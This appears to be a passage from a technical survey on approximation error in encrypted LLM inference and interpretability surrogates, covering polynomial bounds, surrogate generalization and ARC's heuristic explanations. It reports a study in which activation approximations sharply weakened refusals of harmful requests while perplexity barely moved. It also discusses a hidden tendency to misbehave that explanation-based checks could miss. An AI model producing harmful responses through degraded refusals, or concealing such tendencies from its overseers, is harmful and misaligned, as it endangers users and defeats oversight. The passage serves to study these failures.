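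Ordinary programs also subtract the largest score from every score, which leaves softmax unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1. Finding the largest score takes comparisons, so Themis subtracts a fixed estimate based on sample text instead. If a prompt produces a score above the estimate, the exponential's input falls outside the polynomial's interval. If the estimate is too high, the interval has to be longer, which can require more rounds of squaring. Most layers use two rounds, but the first two use four and the last uses five.

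### Keeping the inverse square root away from zero

A polynomial version of RMSNorm has to approximate 1/√v, where v is the mean of the squared entries plus a small constant. It can do this only on an interval from a positive number a to a larger number b, because 1/√v grows without limit near zero, while a polynomial stays bounded on any finite interval.

The necessary degree depends on the ratio b/a. In the error bound for analytic functions, the ellipse cannot contain the point that corresponds to v = 0, so ρ must stay below

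(√b + √a)/(√b − √a).

For a ratio of 30, which Park and colleagues use, raising the degree by about 19 reduces the error by a factor of 1,000. For a ratio of 10,000, the same reduction requires raising the degree by about 345.

A constant of 10⁻⁵ keeps v above zero, so some interval covers every possible input. But if v can be as high as 100, the ratio is 10 million, and each 1,000-fold reduction in error requires raising the polynomial's degree by about 11,000. Computing such a polynomial on encrypted data would take far too long, so in practice the interval has to come from observed values.

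LayerNorm applies the same inverse square root to the variance, which can be tiny even when the vector has a large norm, so a lower bound on the variance is harder to justify.

RMSNorm multiplies all the entries of a vector by the same number, so inside the interval, the polynomial's error affects only the length of the normalized vector, as long as the polynomial stays positive. If the polynomial's error is at most τ, the relative error in the length is at most τ√b. For τ = 0.01, this bound is 1% when b = 1 and 10% when b = 100.

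Outside the interval, the vector can reverse direction. The best straight line for 1/√v between 1 and 4 is about 1.10 − v/6, with an error of at most 0.063 on that interval. At v = 9 the line gives −0.40 instead of 0.33, so the normalized vector points the opposite way. At v = 100 the normalized vector has a root-mean-square size of about 156 instead of 1, so later layers receive inputs far larger than normalization should allow.

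### Outliers and calibrated intervals

A few extreme values can make all these intervals much longer. In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found RMSNorm inputs as large as 2,244. Values like this occur when the model first processes certain special tokens, so Park and colleagues put a short prefix of such tokens before the prompt. The prefix doesn't depend on the prompt, so the server can process it in advance without encryption. This reduced the largest RMSNorm input to 7.65 and the largest SiLU input from 23.0 to 10.8, but the largest softmax input only from 39.2 to 32.8.

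Other outliers consistently appear in the same few coordinates, and rotating the vectors spreads these large values across more coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, a suitable rotation turns a vector with a single nonzero entry of 100 into one with 4,096 entries of 1.56 or −1.56. The next weight matrix absorbs the inverse rotation, so the network still computes exactly the same function. But a rotation preserves length, so it can't narrow the range of v in RMSNorm. Unlike the rotation, the prefix changes the function slightly, because later tokens can attend to it. Using the prefix and rotation together reduced the largest output of the MLPs' final matrix from 311 to 1.9.

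Fan and colleagues used this preprocessing as their baseline, although they mention only the rotations when describing their implementation. They recorded the smallest and largest inputs to each function in each layer on sample text, then widened the intervals by a factor of 1.2. For RMSNorm, the lower limit presumably has to be divided by 1.2, since multiplying it would narrow the interval.

The paper compares activations on two text collections, WikiText-2 and C4, to check whether the intervals suit other text. The 99th percentile of the input sizes was typically the same, though it differed at some positions. This is weak support for the intervals, because they must contain the largest value, not just 99% of values. Each token produces 14,336 SiLU inputs per layer, so a 128-token prompt produces about 59 million across all layers. If one in a million were out of range, that prompt would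 still produce about 59 out-of-range inputs.

A single such input could cause a serious error. A polynomial of degree 23 that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval can reach about 820,000 at a point 20% further from the centre than the interval's end. Park and colleagues therefore use conservative ranges for their polynomials. They are less strict about bootstrapping, the operation that refreshes a ciphertext after many multiplications, because a value twice as large as expected reduces precision there by only two bits.

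Fan and colleagues mention out-of-range checks in addition to the safety margin, but they describe only the margin. They could check the ranges on unencrypted test prompts. During encrypted inference, the values are hidden from the server, and testing whether one is out of range would require a comparison.

### Choosing tolerances by injecting errors

Themis starts with a tolerance of 2⁻¹² for every function, a value taken from Park and colleagues. They simulated the limited precision and noise of CKKS in unencrypted runs and measured perplexity. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose from 6.13 to 6.33 at a precision of 2⁻⁹ but didn't change at 2⁻¹².

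Looser tolerances allow lower-degree polynomials, but testing every candidate with real polynomials would take a long time. Fan and colleagues therefore kept the exact functions and added independent random errors to their outputs, drawn uniformly between −τ and τ. They accepted a tolerance if perplexity rose by at most 0.001. A tolerance of 0.00226 for all the functions, about nine times the starting value, passed this test. At 0.00284, perplexity rose by 0.047.

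They then loosened the functions' tolerances one at a time, with random errors in all the others. They began with SiLU because it has the most inputs and because a lower degree there also speeds up the matrix multiplication that follows. They kept the tolerance for the inverse square roots inside softmax at 2⁻¹² throughout. Finally, they used the Remez algorithm to build a polynomial for each function in each layer. The degrees in the table are totals over all 32 layers.

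| Function | Final tolerance | Total degree at 2⁻¹² | Total degree at final tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before attention | 0.0099 | 8,032 | 7,962 |
| RMSNorm before the MLP | 0.0099 | 6,848 | 6,741 |
| Exponential in softmax | 0.0031 | 544 | 279 |
| Inverse square root in softmax | 0.00024 | 6,976 | 6,976 |
| SiLU | 0.0199 | 2,048 | 736 |
| All functions | | 24,448 | 22,694 |

The average degree for SiLU fell from 64 to 23. The final tolerance for SiLU is just below 0.02, and those for RMSNorm are just below 0.01. The search may therefore have stopped at preset upper limits instead of at the point where perplexity began to worsen.

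The degrees for RMSNorm before attention are probably higher than they need to be, though the paper doesn't discuss this. They average about 250, and loosening the tolerance by a factor of 40 lowers them by only about two. If the polynomials converge slowly enough to need a degree of 250, loosening the tolerance should lower the degree by much more. If two extra degrees do reduce the error by a factor of 40, a degree of around ten should be enough.

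Fan and colleagues tested the finished polynomials on 1,016 tokens from WikiText-2:

| Version of the model | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact functions | 12.67 | |
| Polynomials with tolerance 2⁻¹² | 12.79 | 0.122 |
| Polynomials with final tolerances | 12.79 | 0.119 |

All three results come from unencrypted runs. The paper has only a placeholder for the encrypted model's perplexity. In a separate test, three encrypted runs of one prompt all produced the expected next token.

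The increase of about 0.12 is more than 100 times the 0.001 that the injection test allowed. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that random errors only approximate polynomial errors. Independent random errors partly cancel, whereas a polynomial makes the same error every time it receives the same input. But this difference can't explain most of the increase, because the polynomials with a tolerance of 2⁻¹² did no better, even though their SiLU errors are about 80 times smaller. The cause is more likely something both versions share, such as the inverse square roots in softmax, the nearly unchanged RMSNorm polynomials or the intervals. Inputs outside the intervals could produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

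### Bounds on functions and measurements on the model

The proved error bounds for Themis cover only the individual functions. For example, every SiLU polynomial stays within 0.0199 of SiLU throughout its layer's interval, if the program found every peak of the error. Whether inputs stay within the intervals and how the combined errors affect the model's output are empirical questions.

A bound for a single MLP would be fairly easy to derive. Llama's MLP computes W(SiLU(g) ⊙ u), where g and u are two linear maps of the normalized input. If the polynomial is within τ of SiLU on an interval that contains every entry of g, replacing SiLU with the polynomial changes the output by at most τ‖W‖‖u‖.

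Extending the bound to the whole model is difficult because of the residual growth factor, which for 64 steps is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, even with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every step. Proving that all inputs stay in range would also require covering every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁶⁵⁰ prompts of 128 tokens.

### A statistical error estimate for softmax

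*CGF-Softmax* (2026) describes a softmax surrogate that needs neither a division nor the largest score. It treats the n scores for one query as random draws from a distribution, and replaces the sum of their exponentials with n times the expected exponential. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², that expectation is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the attention weight for score xᵢ becomes

exp(xᵢ − μ − σ²/2 − ln n).

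The server can compute the mean and variance with additions and multiplications, so it only has to approximate a single exponential. In the paper's tests on an encrypted 256 × 256 matrix of scores, this took 3.25 seconds, compared with 108 seconds for Cho and colleagues' algorithm.

Before the exponential is approximated, every weight has the same relative error, |1 − A/E|, where A is the actual average of the exponentials and E is the expected value. The ratios between weights are therefore exact, and only their total is wrong. The paper proves that if the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that this error exceeds any fixed threshold approaches zero as n grows.

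This is a much weaker guarantee than the bound of 2η/(1 − η), which holds for every set of scores. Scores for the same query are usually not independent, because they all depend on that query and on tokens that have influenced one another in earlier layers. The theorem also uses the true expectation E, while the practical method uses the formula for a normal distribution. If one of 128 tokens has a score of 10 and the rest have scores of 0, that token's true weight is 0.994, but the formula gives 108. If half the scores are 5 and half are −5, the formula makes every weight about 3,600 times too small.

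The errors are also substantial in trained models. The formula's exponent omits terms that depend on the shape of the distribution. In DeiT-Base, an image classifier, the sum of the two main omitted terms had a standard deviation of 6.81 before fine-tuning and 3.85 after it. Unless later terms compensate, omitting 3.85 from the exponent changes the weights by a factor of 47.

The fine-tuned models are still accurate. On three text classification tasks, Llama-3.2-1B scored 86.67%, 92.99% and 93.11% with ordinary softmax, and 87.02%, 92.86% and 92.43% with the new version and further training. The further training evidently adapted the network to the new function, even where that function is a poor approximation of softmax. The resulting model is useful for encrypted inference, but its error relative to the original model is unknown, so an explanation of how it works might not apply to the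 original.

### Similar perplexity, different behaviour

A model can also keep its perplexity but behave differently in ways that matter. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They tested ten models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families on 520 such requests and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. The approximations replaced activation functions with polynomials, set small activations to zero or rounded activations to fewer bits.

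In several cases, refusals weakened long before perplexity changed much:

| Model and approximation | Perplexity, before and after | Harmful responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewest activations set to zero | 8.05, 8.05 | 0.19%, 5.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more activations set to zero | 8.05, 8.09 | 0.19%, 28.85% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, simulated random errors | 7.84, 7.91 | 1.34%, 56.73% |

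The evidence is less clear for polynomials. Zhang and colleagues simulated four private-inference systems by adding noise of equivalent size to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Harmful responses rose to between 21% and 58%, but perplexity also rose, to between 11.3 and 43.7. In the test cited in the paper's introduction, harmful responses rose from 0.19% to 69.23% and perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79, although the introduction says there was almost no effect on utility.

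Perplexity is averaged over encyclopedia text that contains few, if any, requests a model should refuse, so an approximation can greatly affect refusals while barely changing perplexity. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first-layer activations for harmful and harmless requests were clearly distinct before approximation but overlapped considerably afterward. Zhang and colleagues report that simulating approximation errors during safety training makes refusals more robust.

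The perplexity of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose by 0.9% in the test with random errors, about the same as the 1% increase from the polynomials in Themis. The errors differ in kind and size, so the similar increases are not evidence that Themis weakens refusals. But Fan and colleagues' tests could not have detected weaker refusals, because they measured perplexity only on WikiText-2 and used the base version of Llama-3-8B, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests.

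## Surrogates that fit the data and fail on new inputs

Interpretability researchers can miss serious errors in a surrogate if they test it only on inputs like the ones they built it from. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with their surrogates on familiar inputs and then on inputs that differed systematically.

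### Brackets in new patterns and at new depths

Their first transformer completes sequences of balanced brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. It has two layers with one attention head each and was trained on 200,000 sequences. To predict a closing bracket, it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second attends to the most recent open bracket at the same depth.

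Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head, which scores earlier tokens by multiplying a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each token. They built three kinds of surrogate:

- SVD. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, computed the singular vectors of the collection, and kept only each vector's components along the first few.
- Clustering. They sorted the same vectors into clusters and replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre.
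- One-hot attention. They gave all the attention to the token with the highest score, which requires no data.

Each test set contained 20,000 sequences, and only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners counted.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | SVD and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns with different bracket types | perfect | close match | close match |
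| New patterns, up to 10 levels | nearly perfect | worse match | close match |
| Deeper nesting, up to 20 levels | about 75% | worse match | slightly more accurate than the original |

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD surrogate matched the original model's predictions on nearly all the familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the surrogate's predictions differed considerably from it. Anyone who studied only the surrogate would have underestimated what the model had learned.

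The surrogate often attends to a bracket two levels too high or too low, because the leading components capture whether a depth is odd or even but blur the exact depth. This distinction is prominent in the keys and queries because matching brackets have an even number of positions between them. At depths 11 and 12, an eight-dimensional surrogate did poorly in cases that the original model handled correctly.

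The surrogate with one-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, generalizing better than the original model. At great depths, the model often gives the correct bracket the highest score but spreads enough attention over other tokens to produce a wrong answer. One-hot attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, so the surrogate avoids these errors. This is the worse mistake for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because the surrogate hides a real weakness.

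### Directions that the training data hardly use

The SVD surrogate can match the data closely and still fail on new inputs, because its error depends on the parts of the query and key that it discards. Let q′ and k′ be the discarded parts of a query q and a key k. The kept and discarded directions are perpendicular, so the score q·k equals the surrogate's score plus q′·k′, and the error is at most ‖q′‖‖k′‖. If no score is wrong by more than η, each attention weight changes by a factor of at most e^(2η).

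The SVD minimizes the average size of the discarded parts over the training sequences, but it doesn't limit their length on other inputs. If both parts have length 0.3 in training, the scores change by at most 0.09 and the attention weights by a factor of at most 1.2. If deeper nesting lengthens both parts to 3, the scores can change by 9 and the weights by a factor of up to 66 million. This explanation is consistent with Friedman and colleagues' plots, where the deeper nesting levels lie closer together in the leading components. The researchers suspect that the model uses additional directions to tell these levels apart.

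When a surrogate is built from the singular values of sampled activations, those values don't bound its error on new inputs. The spectral tail of a bilinear layer does bound the error on every input in a ball, because it is computed from the weights.

Adding deeper sequences to the sample would probably help, but a feature can be essential and still account for little of the variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the two directions of greatest variance in the last hidden layer separated the inputs by the easy feature and barely showed the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap in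 variance but didn't close it. A surrogate that kept only those two directions would probably lose the output for the hard feature.

### Uneven results on code and other tasks

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character. They simplified one attention head at a time with SVD and counted how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original, considering only cases the original got right. The two models consistently agreed more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

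The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. This head appears to copy earlier text, which requires precise attention. Agreement on whitespace and keywords fell less, perhaps because nearby characters are enough to predict them.

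More deeply nested Java functions produced no discernible gap. The researchers suggest that human-written code contains other contextual clues to which bracket comes next. On SCAN, a task of translating instructions into sequences of actions, they found no gap for new combinations with the verb "jump" and a small one for longer sequences.

These results show that a surrogate can fail on new inputs, but all the models are small, so the results don't show how often this happens in large ones. The difference between Java and the other languages is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005), but the test compares averages from only three trained models. Simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

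*Faithful to What?* (2025) extends the argument to linear surrogates, which it fits to networks trained on regression tasks. Some surrogates matched the network's outputs closely but lost most of the network's advantage over simpler models, and several predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on the data directly. A surrogate can explain 95% of the variance in a network's outputs and still miss that entire advantage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general problem in statistical terms, treating an explanation as an estimate from a finite sample of questions about the network.

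### The case for proof

Gross and colleagues address this by requiring a proof. Their proofs assume the worst about every omitted part, so omitting a part that matters lowers the bound. A proof about the bracket model over all sequences with up to ten levels would have to cover the new patterns too, and the discarded directions would weaken the proof or make it fail. The proof would cover 20 levels only if its stated domain included them.

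This is why a bound's tightness can measure the quality of an explanation when the competing proofs need similar amounts of computation. A loose bound may also be a sign that something is unexplained. In very preliminary work on modular addition, researchers replaced supposedly unimportant parts of a model with random noise. The results worsened in much the same way as the proofs did, which suggests that some of the apparent noise was structure that nobody had described.

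### The case for presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center, which works on aligning AI systems with human intent, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to bound every way the parts can interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the worst-case errors accumulate.

Proving that something has no structure is hard even in simple mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives this estimate. The Center proposes similar estimates for networks, called heuristic explanations. Heuristic explanations use the structure people have found, assume that everything else is independent, and can be revised. For the max-of-four transformer, such an estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs were.

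In the earlier network with 1,000 pairs of neurons, the rounding errors of −0.02x cancel exactly, but interval propagation gives an output error bound of 20. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, treating the 2,000 errors as independent gives an output error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.26, which is much closer to the true error of zero.

Now suppose the output adds all 2,000 neurons instead of subtracting half of them. The same presumption gives an average error of −20, again with a standard deviation of 0.26, so an error below −25 seems practically impossible. The actual error is −40x, which is below −25 for three eighths of inputs. Interval propagation gives the exact range, from −40 to 0. The heuristic estimate becomes correct in both cases once it takes into account that all the neurons share the same x.

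### Surprise accounting

The Center grades heuristic explanations by surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. An explanation's total surprise is the number of bits in the coincidences it points out, plus the bits of surprise that the behaviour still holds for someone who knows them. The two parts correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound.

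A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates reads six bits and returns TRUE on all 64 possible inputs. Its last gate combines the outputs of two halves, which both read the same six bits.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half is the negation of the other | 17 | 0 | 17 |

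Without an explanation, each output of the circuit is as surprising as a coin toss. Treating the output as an OR of two random bits makes it TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 0.415 bits of surprise per input. The last explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. Each half has five gates that could be AND or OR and 11 connections that could include a NOT, so 16 choices in one half must be exactly those that negate the other half. These 16 bits, plus one for the OR, explain the behaviour completely. Only this explanation is a proof, because an OR of a statement and its negation is always TRUE.

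The ranking depends on the number of tests to explain. After 20 tests, all TRUE, the OR explanation has the lower total, at 9.3 bits, but wrongly predicts FALSE for a quarter of the untested inputs. From 39 tests onward, the full explanation has the lower total and correctly predicts TRUE for every untested input. The Center hopes to learn about rare behaviour by finding the best explanation of the samples and working out what it implies for other inputs.

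### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses random sampling as the standard for judging heuristic estimates. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs estimates the mean output with a mean squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The paper's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the network's structure, can always be at least as accurate in the same time if it has a suitable explanation that is, at most, about as long as the list of weights. Such an explanation could simply record the answer to a single question, so the estimate has to be accurate on average over many questions about the network.

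A mechanistic estimate never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, the best estimate of its average output from its known structure is zero, and 100 test runs all return 1. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the tests show the output for only those 100 inputs. If the network always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is far too low until someone finds the reason. The Center accepts this error because a network could behave well on every tested input and badly elsewhere.

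The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output for Gaussian inputs without running the network. They describe each layer's activations by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. A weight matrix transforms the cumulants by a simple rule. For the activation function, the method uses a polynomial expansion and drops the higher terms. The means in the last layer are the estimate.

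For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method provably needs less time than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width, when the required error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current programs spend most of their running time on other steps.

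The method also estimates the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. The method still outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to about one in 57 million.

None of this yet applies to an ordinary trained model. Wu and colleagues list trained networks, adversarially chosen networks and real-world input data as open problems. In 2025, the Center reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on earlier research, reports that methods with access to a model's internals beat naive sampling, and that the team has since moved to simpler models.

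### Rare inputs and chosen inputs

A heuristic estimate can assign a probability to an event that no sample contains, but the result depends heavily on the presumption of independence. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

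An attacker would look for such coincidences. Even a correct probability of 10⁻¹⁸ doesn't rule out an input that triggers the catastrophe, and an attacker needs only one. The estimate is therefore useful when inputs come from the stated distribution. To be useful against an attacker, it would have to cover the distribution of inputs that the attacker produces.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concedes that an estimate that assumes independence can perform terribly. ARC claims that some further structure explains the failure whenever this happens, but the paper also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial problem of finding and using structure. Someone might also scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished network could reveal its structure. ARC therefore plans to record structure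 as it forms during training, which doesn't help a researcher who has only the finished weights.

A critic argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a search for explanations of a network's training performance could miss a hidden tendency to misbehave. An explanation has limited capacity, and the tendency may contribute nothing to that performance. The SVD surrogate similarly left out directions that it didn't need for shallow brackets. A reply from someone at the Center claims much clearer answers in 2026. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the Center's executive director, gives a less than 50% chance that explanations are about as easy to find as the behaviours themselves, and about a 10% chance that the Center will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

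A proven but vacuous bound holds for both a perfect surrogate and a useless one, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It also can't mislead a reader who understands it, whereas a heuristic estimate stated with confidence can. For a large model with only a vacuous bound, a heuristic estimate or a sample is the better guide to typical behaviour, but neither guarantees a limit on the worst-case error.

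### Smaller domains, probabilistic bounds and error terms

One way to keep part of the guarantee is to use the surrogate only where it is reliable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models, in which an interpretable component handles the inputs in a coverage region and a more complex model handles the rest. The interpretable component's share of the inputs measures the hybrid's transparency. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how a region is defined and what share of test cases has an acceptable fit.

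For the bracket model, the region could contain every sequence on which ‖q′‖‖k′‖ stays below a chosen limit. A program that runs the original model can check each new input and flag those outside the region. If deep nesting does lengthen the discarded parts, the flags would warn of it even if nobody had thought to test it.

A second compromise is a bound that holds for most inputs. If a share p of inputs has an error above ε, the chance that N independent random inputs include none of them is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). So if a test of N such inputs finds no error above ε, p is at most ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 20,000 inputs, the limit is 0.015%. This calculation doesn't require access to the weights and works for models of any size.

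The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If a new distribution makes no group of inputs more than ten times as likely as before, the share with large errors is at most ten times as high, so the limit becomes 0.15%. New bracket patterns had zero probability in the test on familiar patterns, so no such factor exists for them. A surrogate could agree with the model on all 20,000 familiar sequences and disagree on every new one.

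The third option is to attach an error term to the surrogate, as LiGAR does for activation functions. For one-hot attention, the term is simple. If the original head gives a share p of its attention to tokens other than the top one, and every value vector has length at most B, the outputs of the original head and the one-hot version differ by at most 2pB. At great depths p increases, so the error term grows where the surrogate starts to look better than the model. A surrogate with this term would return a range of possible scores, and it would leave the prediction undecided where that range allows two different brackets.

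An error term can also be partly proved and partly estimated. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. One could then prove a bound for the structured part, estimate the effect of the random part, and state which errors are proved and which are presumed. The estimate would be too low if the random part contained unnoticed structure, as the unexplained remainder in the max-of-four model may have. Gross and colleagues mention the more drastic option of training the model further until it matches the explanation and the noise disappears. The explanation would then describe only the retrained model, as with the converted TinyLlama.
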